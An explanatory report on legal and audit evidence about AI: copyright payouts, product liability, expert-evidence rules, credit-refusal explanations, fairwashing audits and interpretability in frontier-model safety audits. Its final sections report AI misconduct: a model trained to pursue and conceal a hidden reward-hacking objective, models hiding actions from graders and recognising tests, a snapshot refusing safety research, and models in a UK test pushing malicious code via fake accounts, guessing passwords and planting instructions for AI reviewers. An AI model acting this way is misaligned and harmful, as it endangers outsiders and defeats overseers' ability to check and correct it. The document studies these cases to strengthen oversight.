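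A book qualified for payment if it was in the pirated collections Anthropic had downloaded, it had a standard identification number, and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Clerks could check all three conditions against lists. A book's influence on Anthropic's models didn't affect how the money was divided, because the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use and the remaining claims concerned the pirated copies themselves.

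Equal payments also fit American law, which lets owners of registered works claim a fixed sum instead of proving profits or losses. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and the settlement pays about four times the minimum. As with STIM's equal shares for training, the settlement pays the same for a rarely read book as for a bestseller.

### When a model injures someone

Copyright claimants can put two texts side by side, but someone injured by an AI system has to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the explanation may lie inside the model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data, so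 it wouldn't help a songwriter whose work a model had copied.

Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once they have presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

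Disclosure may not be enough if the evidence is too complicated to interpret. The directive therefore requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both when the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it, especially because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Under the directive's preamble, people who sue over an AI system don't have to explain how its characteristics make causation hard to prove.

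A medical app might tell a man with chest pain to rest at home, where he has a heart attack. If his lawyer enters 100 similar descriptions and the app gives the same advice for 40 of them, that behavioural evidence could be enough to show that a defect is likely, without anyone examining the model's activations.

The manufacturer would have more reason to examine them. It might present an interpretability finding that the app had detected the danger signs and that the wrong advice came from a detail the patient had entered incorrectly. This could be true, but the manufacturer controls the model, can try several methods and would present the result that helped it most. The claimant could use the disclosure rules to ask for the other results, and for white-box access so that another expert could repeat the analysis.

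### Getting a score past a judge

Meese, Taylor Wessing and Simmons & Simmons describe the Munich, London and California rulings, and none of them mentions an influence score or interpretability finding among the evidence. If a party offered one in an American federal court, the judge would first have to decide whether to admit it.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges have also considered whether researchers have tested and published a method, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists accept it.

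Influence functions would do well on a court's publication criterion but badly on its error-rate criterion. An expert couldn't fairly cite MAGIC's close match with retraining on small language models to support D-TRAK's scores for a music generator. Neither method's test results would give its error rate on a commercial model that nobody had retrained.

An interpretability finding would be harder still to defend, because there is often no agreed right answer to check it against. Even if an expert altered the relevant activations and the model's behaviour changed as predicted, the other side could ask how many other patterns the expert had tried, and whether altering those would have had the same effect.

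Parties might try to avoid Rule 702's reliability requirements by submitting a computer's output without an expert. A songwriter, for example, could submit an attribution service's printout with a percentage for each song. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same requirements to this machine-generated evidence. The new rule wouldn't change much for a party that brings an expert, since Rule 702 already covers the expert's testimony.

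A court may admit conflicting scores, because each side can hire an expert who prefers a different method and both methods may meet the standard. The court must then still decide which score to believe. Federal judges can also appoint their own expert under Rule 706. The judge could ask that expert to commit to a method, its settings and the test questions before running it, while neither side knows whom the result will favour.

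## Explanations of credit refusals and fairness audits

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, which makes lending the longest-running case of explanations with legal weight. The lender builds the scoring model, chooses how to explain it and writes the explanation. The refused applicant may then use it to challenge the lender.

### What an American lender must disclose

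The duty to explain credit refusals comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, sets out the details in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe factors that it actually scored. It must include a principal reason even if the connection to repaying a loan is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

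A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Its notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

### How a score becomes a reason

Many lenders use scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons for a refusal from a scorecard. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

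The choice can change the main reason. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and Elena scores 70.

| | Income | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena's points | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Average at or slightly above the pass mark | 40 | 61 | 101 |
| Average of all applicants | 65 | 55 | 120 |

Compared with people who barely passed, Elena is 10 points short on income and 21 short on payment history, so the main reason for her refusal is payment history. Compared with all applicants, she is 35 points short on income and 15 short on payment history, so the main reason is income. The lender could list both factors if there were only two, but with forty it has to leave most of them out, and the baseline helps determine which ones.

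This matters to Elena if one of the late payments in her file belongs to someone else, because she would have a reason to check the file if the notice listed payment history but not if it listed income.

A neural network has no points table, so a lender would need feature attribution to find the reasons. SHAP, a common method, applies the Shapley value to a single decision, treating the applicant's inputs as the contributors. To measure the score "without" an input, the software fills in values from a reference dataset, such as other applicants' records. The lender can then drop the inputs that raised the score, merge related ones, and describe in the notice those that lowered it most. On a scorecard like Elena's, SHAP gives exactly the shortfalls calculated above. Choosing the reference dataset is the same decision as choosing between the CFPB's two averages.

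### American rules in late 2026

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published circulars on how lenders' duty to explain credit refusals applies to AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they barred lenders from using the excuse that a model was too complex to explain. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB also told lenders that they couldn't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately identify why they had refused someone.

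The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would reduce its enforcement to what the law requires. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the act and the regulation require them. But lenders now have less official guidance on how to do this with a complex model, and less reason to fear a federal investigation.

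The CFPB has also narrowed the federal rules on lending discrimination. A rule in force since July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed one group, even unintentionally. The agency argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't permit such a test. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, former CFPB official Brad Lipton calls the change an "open invitation" to discriminate and thinks courts may reject it.

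States can still bring cases over unequal effects. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* cites New Jersey's rules on these effects and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender. The settlement stemmed partly from AI models that could have disproportionately harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. But the campaign group Better Markets says the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect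 loan applicants* (2026).

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Access to the data would help Elena whichever baseline the lender used, because she could see the late payment that wasn't hers.

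### Rights to an explanation in Europe

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the main question in the case was what that phrase requires.

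On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which personal data the firm had used and how. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) stresses that the explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision. Neither the algorithm nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

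This standard is stricter than the American one. A notice that listed only "length of residence" could satisfy Regulation B, but a European applicant couldn't learn from it how the lender had used that information.

Two other European laws contain similar rights. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, and for a person to review it. The directive therefore covers cases in which a bank employee makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the directive requires. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of decisions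 based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that evaluate creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Court of Justice suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have affected the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Elena's could be that she would have got the loan with 30 more points for income. But 30 more points for payment history, or 15 more for each, would also have been enough, so the lender can again choose which explanation to give.

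*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. An applicant could be told, correctly, that a higher income would have got her the loan, without learning that her file contains someone else's late payment. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies a related problem with explanations that conflict with common sense, such as one implying that a higher income would have hurt the applicant. Such an explanation suggests that the model makes errors about people with similar data, but most models make some, so it doesn't prove that the model was wrong about this applicant.

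### Why the applicant can't win an argument about reasons

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanation methods can't do what the law expects of them. These methods, such as SHAP and counterfactuals, explain a complex model's decision after the model has made it.

They argue that a lender, unlike engineers debugging their own model, benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest, because a refused applicant may use it against the lender.

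The lender also has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person's result from a single model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large role to the first input, while DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In an artificial example, changing the reference dataset moved almost all the attribution from one input to another.

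When explanations differ, there is no true answer to check them against. Some methods examine how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, and others compare the applicant with other people. Both approaches are sensible, but they measure different things. An expert can rule out an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, but can't prove that one of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

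The lender can therefore pick whichever reasonable explanation suits it. An applicant who objects can only offer another reasonable explanation, which the lender is free to reject.

This argument is convincing for Elena's main reason, where neither baseline is wrong. But an examiner who can submit test cases could still catch a lender that lists a factor its model never used, by varying that factor and seeing that the output doesn't change. Bordt and colleagues also used small public datasets, so their results show that methods can disagree, but not how often a real lender's main reasons would change.

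### Fixing the method by regulation

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the law can work without a true explanation of a credit refusal. Accountants can spread the cost of a machine over five years or ten, and neither gives the true annual cost. Once a rule fixes the period, anyone with the records can check the accounts. A regulator could likewise prescribe one attribution method and one baseline. Applicants could then object that the lender had broken the rule, which is much easier to prove than that its explanation was untrue.

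Elena's case shows how detailed the rule would have to be. Suppose the regulator requires lenders to use the average among people "at or slightly above" the pass mark. If that means people with 100 to 102 points, the averages might be those in the table, and the main reason would be payment history. If it means people with 100 to 130 points, the averages might be 57 for income and 58 for payment history. Elena would then be 27 points short on income and 18 short on payment history, so the main reason would be income again.

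The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one factor. A lender could score late payments on credit cards, car loans and phone bills separately. If Elena's 21-point shortfall on late payments were divided equally among the three, each would be 7 points, and her 10-point shortfall on income would rank first. The regulator could prevent this by requiring lenders to combine related factors before ranking them, but it would need a list of which factors are related.

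Even under a complete rule, the lender could choose among equally accurate models, as with influence scores. In one test by Bordt and colleagues, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second.

Regulation would still be worthwhile, because a lender that had to register its method, baseline and list of factors in advance couldn't pick the most convenient reason for each applicant. It could still favour one kind of reason across all its refusals, but an examiner would be more likely to notice that.

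Bordt and colleagues suggest that a strict duty to explain might require simple models that people can understand directly. Elena's scorecard is about as simple as a model can be, and it still produced two main reasons. But with a model this simple, the lender could give her the whole table, and she would no longer have to rely on the lender's choice.

### Checking answers against known outcomes

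Bordt and colleagues advise examiners who can submit test cases to ignore the lender's explanations and study its decisions directly. For example, an examiner could compare approval rates for two groups, or change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes. However, studies show that companies can make both their explanations and their answers to auditors look fair when their real decisions aren't. An auditor therefore needs a way to check that the answers come from the model used for real customers.

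Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, propose using cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. For a lender, these could be past borrowers whose repayment is on record. The auditor submits the cases and accepts the answers as honest only if

$$L(h,D_a)<\tau$$

where $h$ stands for the company's answers, $D_a$ is the auditor's data, $L$ is the error rate and $\tau$ is the highest error rate the auditor will tolerate. The auditor separately measures fairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable answers.

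The auditor must keep the data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows which answers the auditor would accept can always give answers that look both fair and honest. This test would therefore not protect an auditor who used a well-known public dataset.

The proof and the rest of the analysis depend on the assumptions that an honest company always passes the error test and that at least one set of answers looks both fair and honest. The company also has an advantage in this analysis because it can see all the questions at once and recognise that they come from an auditor. Real auditors might do better by sending questions one at a time without identifying themselves.

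The test works best when the correct answers differ between the groups. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other repaid their loans, a company can't report equal approval rates without contradicting some of the known outcomes. If both groups repaid at the same rate, the company's answers can look fair without contradicting any outcomes, and the test has no power.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried the method on Minnesota census records, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities. Without a strict limit on errors, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They then set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 cases. For models that recognised smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. For another feature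 of the photographs and for both employment models, a company could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used.

Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. Whether someone will repay a loan is much harder to predict. If the auditor tolerates errors in 20% of 1,000 cases and the lender's real model makes errors in 17%, up to 30 further errors would go unnoticed, enough to change the approval rate of a group of 300 people by 10 percentage points. A stricter limit would allow fewer unnoticed errors but could lead the auditor to accuse an honest lender whose model is mediocre.

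Credit decisions are also hard to audit because nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. The auditor could include people whom other lenders accepted, but would still have no repayment records for those whom every lender refused.

### Comparing two sources

An auditor can compare what a company tells auditors with what it tells customers without knowing the right answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, which they have since rewritten to build on the 2025 work. They show that an auditor with only one source can't distinguish honest answers from altered ones that meet the fairness standard, no matter how many questions the auditor asks.

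For a lender, the second source could be decision letters that real applicants give to the auditor. The auditor submits the same applicants' details through the lender's audit channel and counts how often the two decisions differ. The applicants don't need to be representative of everyone who applied, because the auditor is checking whether the lender gives each person the same decision both times.

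Some mismatches will occur even if the lender is honest. An applicant may have misremembered an income figure, or the auditor may have had to guess a missing detail. If the matching is correct with probability $p$ and the lender altered a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the chance of a mismatch is

$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

The first part covers altered answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second covers honest answers that the auditor matched wrongly. With 100 letters and 95% accurate matching, an honest lender would produce about 5 mismatches, and 10 or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. An auditor who investigated at 10 mismatches would get these results:

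| Answers altered | Expected mismatches | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 48% |
| 10% | 14 | 91% |
| 20% | 23 | Over 99% |

A hundred letters would therefore expose widespread alteration but often miss a small amount.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation because they had no access to a real audit channel. Their model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and it gave women a favourable result only 24% as often as it did men, far below the 80% standard they used. The auditor guessed each person's gender from a first name, with 94.2% accuracy. When the company had altered just enough answers to pass the fairness test, an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons caught it 70% of the time. The formula predicts almost certain detection for the same figures, so a cautious auditor would plan around the 70% rate.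 With about 340 comparisons, the auditor caught the company every time but had fewer queries left for measuring fairness.

The auditor must estimate how accurate the matching is from independent sources, such as a census. If the lender supplied the estimate, it could exaggerate the error rate, and the auditor would then dismiss real mismatches as noise. The lender also mustn't be able to tell which customers are helping the auditor.

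Researchers have already found differences between what companies showed auditors and what they showed the public. During the 2024 European elections, data from TikTok's official channel for researchers didn't match its public app. A software fault can cause such a mismatch, so it shows that the audit data are unreliable but doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend keeping findings of discrimination separate from findings that an auditor was misled, because a lender that discriminates openly calls for a different legal response from one that also misleads its auditor.

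For credit, comparing sources is more promising than checking known outcomes because it works even when repayment is hard to predict, and it covers people whom every lender refused. Collecting enough decision letters is difficult, but a regulator could solve this by asking applicants, when they apply, for permission to use their decisions. New letters would keep arriving after the audit, so the regulator could also notice if the lender later changed its model.

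## Interpretability findings in safety audits of frontier models

An auditor who doubts a lender's answers can check them against repayment records or letters to real applicants. Auditors of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) have less evidence to check against, because they must judge what a model would do in situations that haven't arisen. A model may also behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. Some auditors therefore look inside the model as well. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this in an audit where it wanted the auditors to succeed.

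### A flaw the developer wanted found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers secretly trained a flaw into Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and four teams tried to work out what it was. The flaw concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku that the errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models would score highly. The group also trained it never to admit this objective.

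The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The teams asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of an answer for it to continue, which sometimes led it to mention that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the few training documents that described the 52 errors.

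On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents about reward models in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features. Features are patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that was also active on those documents.

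Anthropic's researchers at first saw this as a way to extract hidden knowledge from a model. But when they searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the model's internals, they found the documents just as easily. The sparse autoencoder did better on a harder problem, explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. A search for similar text returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

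Interpretability succeeded in the game, but a real audit would be harder. The group that planted the flaw knew the right answer and could grade every report, whereas a real auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed a flaw. The training data described the flaw explicitly, which real training data might not do. Anthropic also had no reason to want the teams to fail. It published the comparison with ordinary search, which a company trying to sell the tool might have left out.

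A later tool depends less on access to the audited model's training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both models are rewarded for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the description has to carry information about it. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description can still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main examples with independent methods.

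### What the developer can choose

If a bad finding would delay a release by three months or bring a fine, a developer could avoid the finding without falsifying any measurements, because testing involves many defensible choices. A lender makes the same kind of choice when it picks a baseline for explaining refusals. Anthropic's recent system cards, which report its tests of new models, show where these choices arise. The cards also include much unwelcome news, so they are evidence of how much discretion a developer has, not of Anthropic abusing it.

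Researchers have to choose which of a model's internals to examine, because a sparse autoencoder can produce far more features than anyone could study. They start with concepts that worry them. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card, these included deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). A developer that left deception off its list could truthfully report that it had found no sign of it.

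Someone also has to decide what counts as a finding. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that system card, Anthropic's software flagged training transcripts in which one of these features reached the 99th percentile of activation, then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This is a sensible way to choose what to read, but the number of flags means little. If the percentile comes from the same model's transcripts, the software will flag 1,000 out of every 100,000 for each feature, however honest the model is. With 20 unrelated features, it would flag about 18% of transcripts. The result therefore depends on the filter and on who decides what is worrying.

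*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the American think tank IST, reports that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model broke rules. In one training episode, the internal evidence indicated that the model was working out how to hide its actions from the grader, although it wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad.

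Audit findings also depend on which checkpoint is tested. Anthropic noted that nearly all the severe incidents happened in earlier internal versions of Mythos Preview and called the final version "greatly improved". Developers test models so they can fix problems before release, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer removed a problem or kept training until its tests no longer detected it.

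Outside testers may also receive a version that differs from the product. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though the snapshot often refused to help with the research. The snapshot's results apply to the released model only if Anthropic changed little afterwards. Auditors could record a cryptographic hash of the weights they tested so that the developer could later show whether it had released the same ones.

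Training can also make a measurement unreliable. Suppose a detector flags 90 of every 100 deceptive answers. The developer trains the model to avoid triggering the detector, which then flags only 9 answers in the same test. The model might now give only 10 deceptive answers, with the detector working as well as before, but the result would be the same if the model still gave 100 and the detector missed 91.

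Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on this risk, called "Goodharting" after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures become unreliable once people use them as targets. Anthropic also disclosed that, because of a technical error, the software that scored the model during training had access to the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This matters to auditors who rely on the chain of thought, because the training may have rewarded reasoning for looking good. For the same reason, an auditor might keep one detector secret from the developer, just as a data buyer might hide its test set. Even if the developer acts in good faith, the model may mislead such tools.

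Finally, the developer decides what to publish. Anthropic let its technical employees, including its internal Stress-Testing Team, read the passages it had redacted from a risk document on Mythos Preview. It also promised to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This makes it harder to hide bad news by redacting it, but reviewers can't object to the omission of a test they don't know about. They would need a list of every internal analysis the developer ran, including those that found nothing.

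### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Internal evidence is especially useful when a model can tell it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was far better at recognising tests than earlier models, so Anthropic couldn't easily tell whether its good behaviour would continue outside them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the activation patterns associated with recognising a test and reran some of the tests, the model behaved worse in some cases.

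A model may recognise a test without writing so, so counting how often it mentions being tested isn't enough to measure its awareness of tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this unstated recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 during its pre-release audit. According to Transformer, Mythos Preview appears to show more awareness of tests than Opus 4.6.

A developer has mixed motives about evidence that its model believed it was being tested. Such evidence makes a pass on an honesty test less impressive, but when a model fails a test by attacking someone, evidence that it took the target for a simulation makes the failure look less serious. Both kinds of evidence became important in the summer of 2026.

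### Two accounts of the July 2026 test

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately made such tests permissive, giving the models access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters.

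In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and looked for software that the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub and used fake accounts to press for approval. The project's developer had nothing to do with the test. After another programmer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The project never accepted it, and AISI found no real harm.

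XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on October 23. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) relied on models' actions, their chain of thought, and their answers to direct questions. Its main question was whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, since it had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

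The researchers replayed the attack from just before the model submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 statements indicating that the project's developer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

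With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Safety auditors who only asked the model questions would have gotten reassuring answers even though it continued the attack.

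Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the project's developer was real, they found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 said in 90% of its answers that the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant was a sign that the project was part of the exercise, although many real programmers use such assistants. Every bad argument they observed supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach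 whatever conclusion helps them finish a task.

The replays are strong evidence that lack of information wasn't the only reason Mythos 5 attacked. The training explanation is weaker, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model. They also can't verify that the chain of thought and the answers reflect what caused the behaviour. They used Claude Opus 5 to classify all the results, although it was one of the models they were comparing. A second classifier from another company would have been a useful check.

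### A pre-release verdict and a later test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
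| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its attack rate might have been higher with more space. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently in a more convincing challenge.

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged the model's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, however, Mythos 5 attempted a delivery more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The two findings are compatible, because the system card covered many kinds of behaviour and AISI built its scenarios around one known failure. An overall verdict can therefore reveal little about a particular danger, even when the developer reports it honestly.

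The reasons for not attacking also matter to an auditor. When the models did not attack, the reasoning of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task, while that of Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were removed.

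### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the most serious run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic thought the model strayed somewhat less far from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

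Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models attacked far less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models attacked less because they recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct. The newer Claude models mentioned the possibility of such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

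Each organisation has an interest in how the incident is explained. Anthropic sells the newer models and benefits if customers believe it has fixed the problem. AISI designed a test in which a model could reach real people, and it would look better if most of the blame fell on the model. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions for some of AISI's challenges also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. AISI has been open about its own part. It published the incident, changed its procedures, and wrote that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves.

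The two organisations also shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so the agreement between their reports is not fully independent. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. METR is also investigating other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. For that investigation, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks.

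Researchers could help settle the disagreement by weakening the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and repeating AISI's 100 scenarios. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if the models still hardly ever attacked, while AISI's doubt would look justified if attacks became common. The researchers would also need to weaken some unrelated patterns by the same amount for comparison, because any interference might make a model behave worse.

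Anthropic could run this experiment today, but it has a stake in the result. AISI could make the result more credible by choosing the patterns, the scenarios and the threshold for success in advance, or by running the experiment itself with white-box access.

### Whether internal evidence can convince anyone

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that evidence from a model's internals alone would lead a company to take costly action. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, he imagines a detector that predicts terrible consequences from an action the model proposes, though human experts can't see anything wrong with the action even after someone explains it. Managers would have to give up a valuable product because of a reading they couldn't check, and Greenblatt thinks most wouldn't, even if the method had an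 excellent record. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

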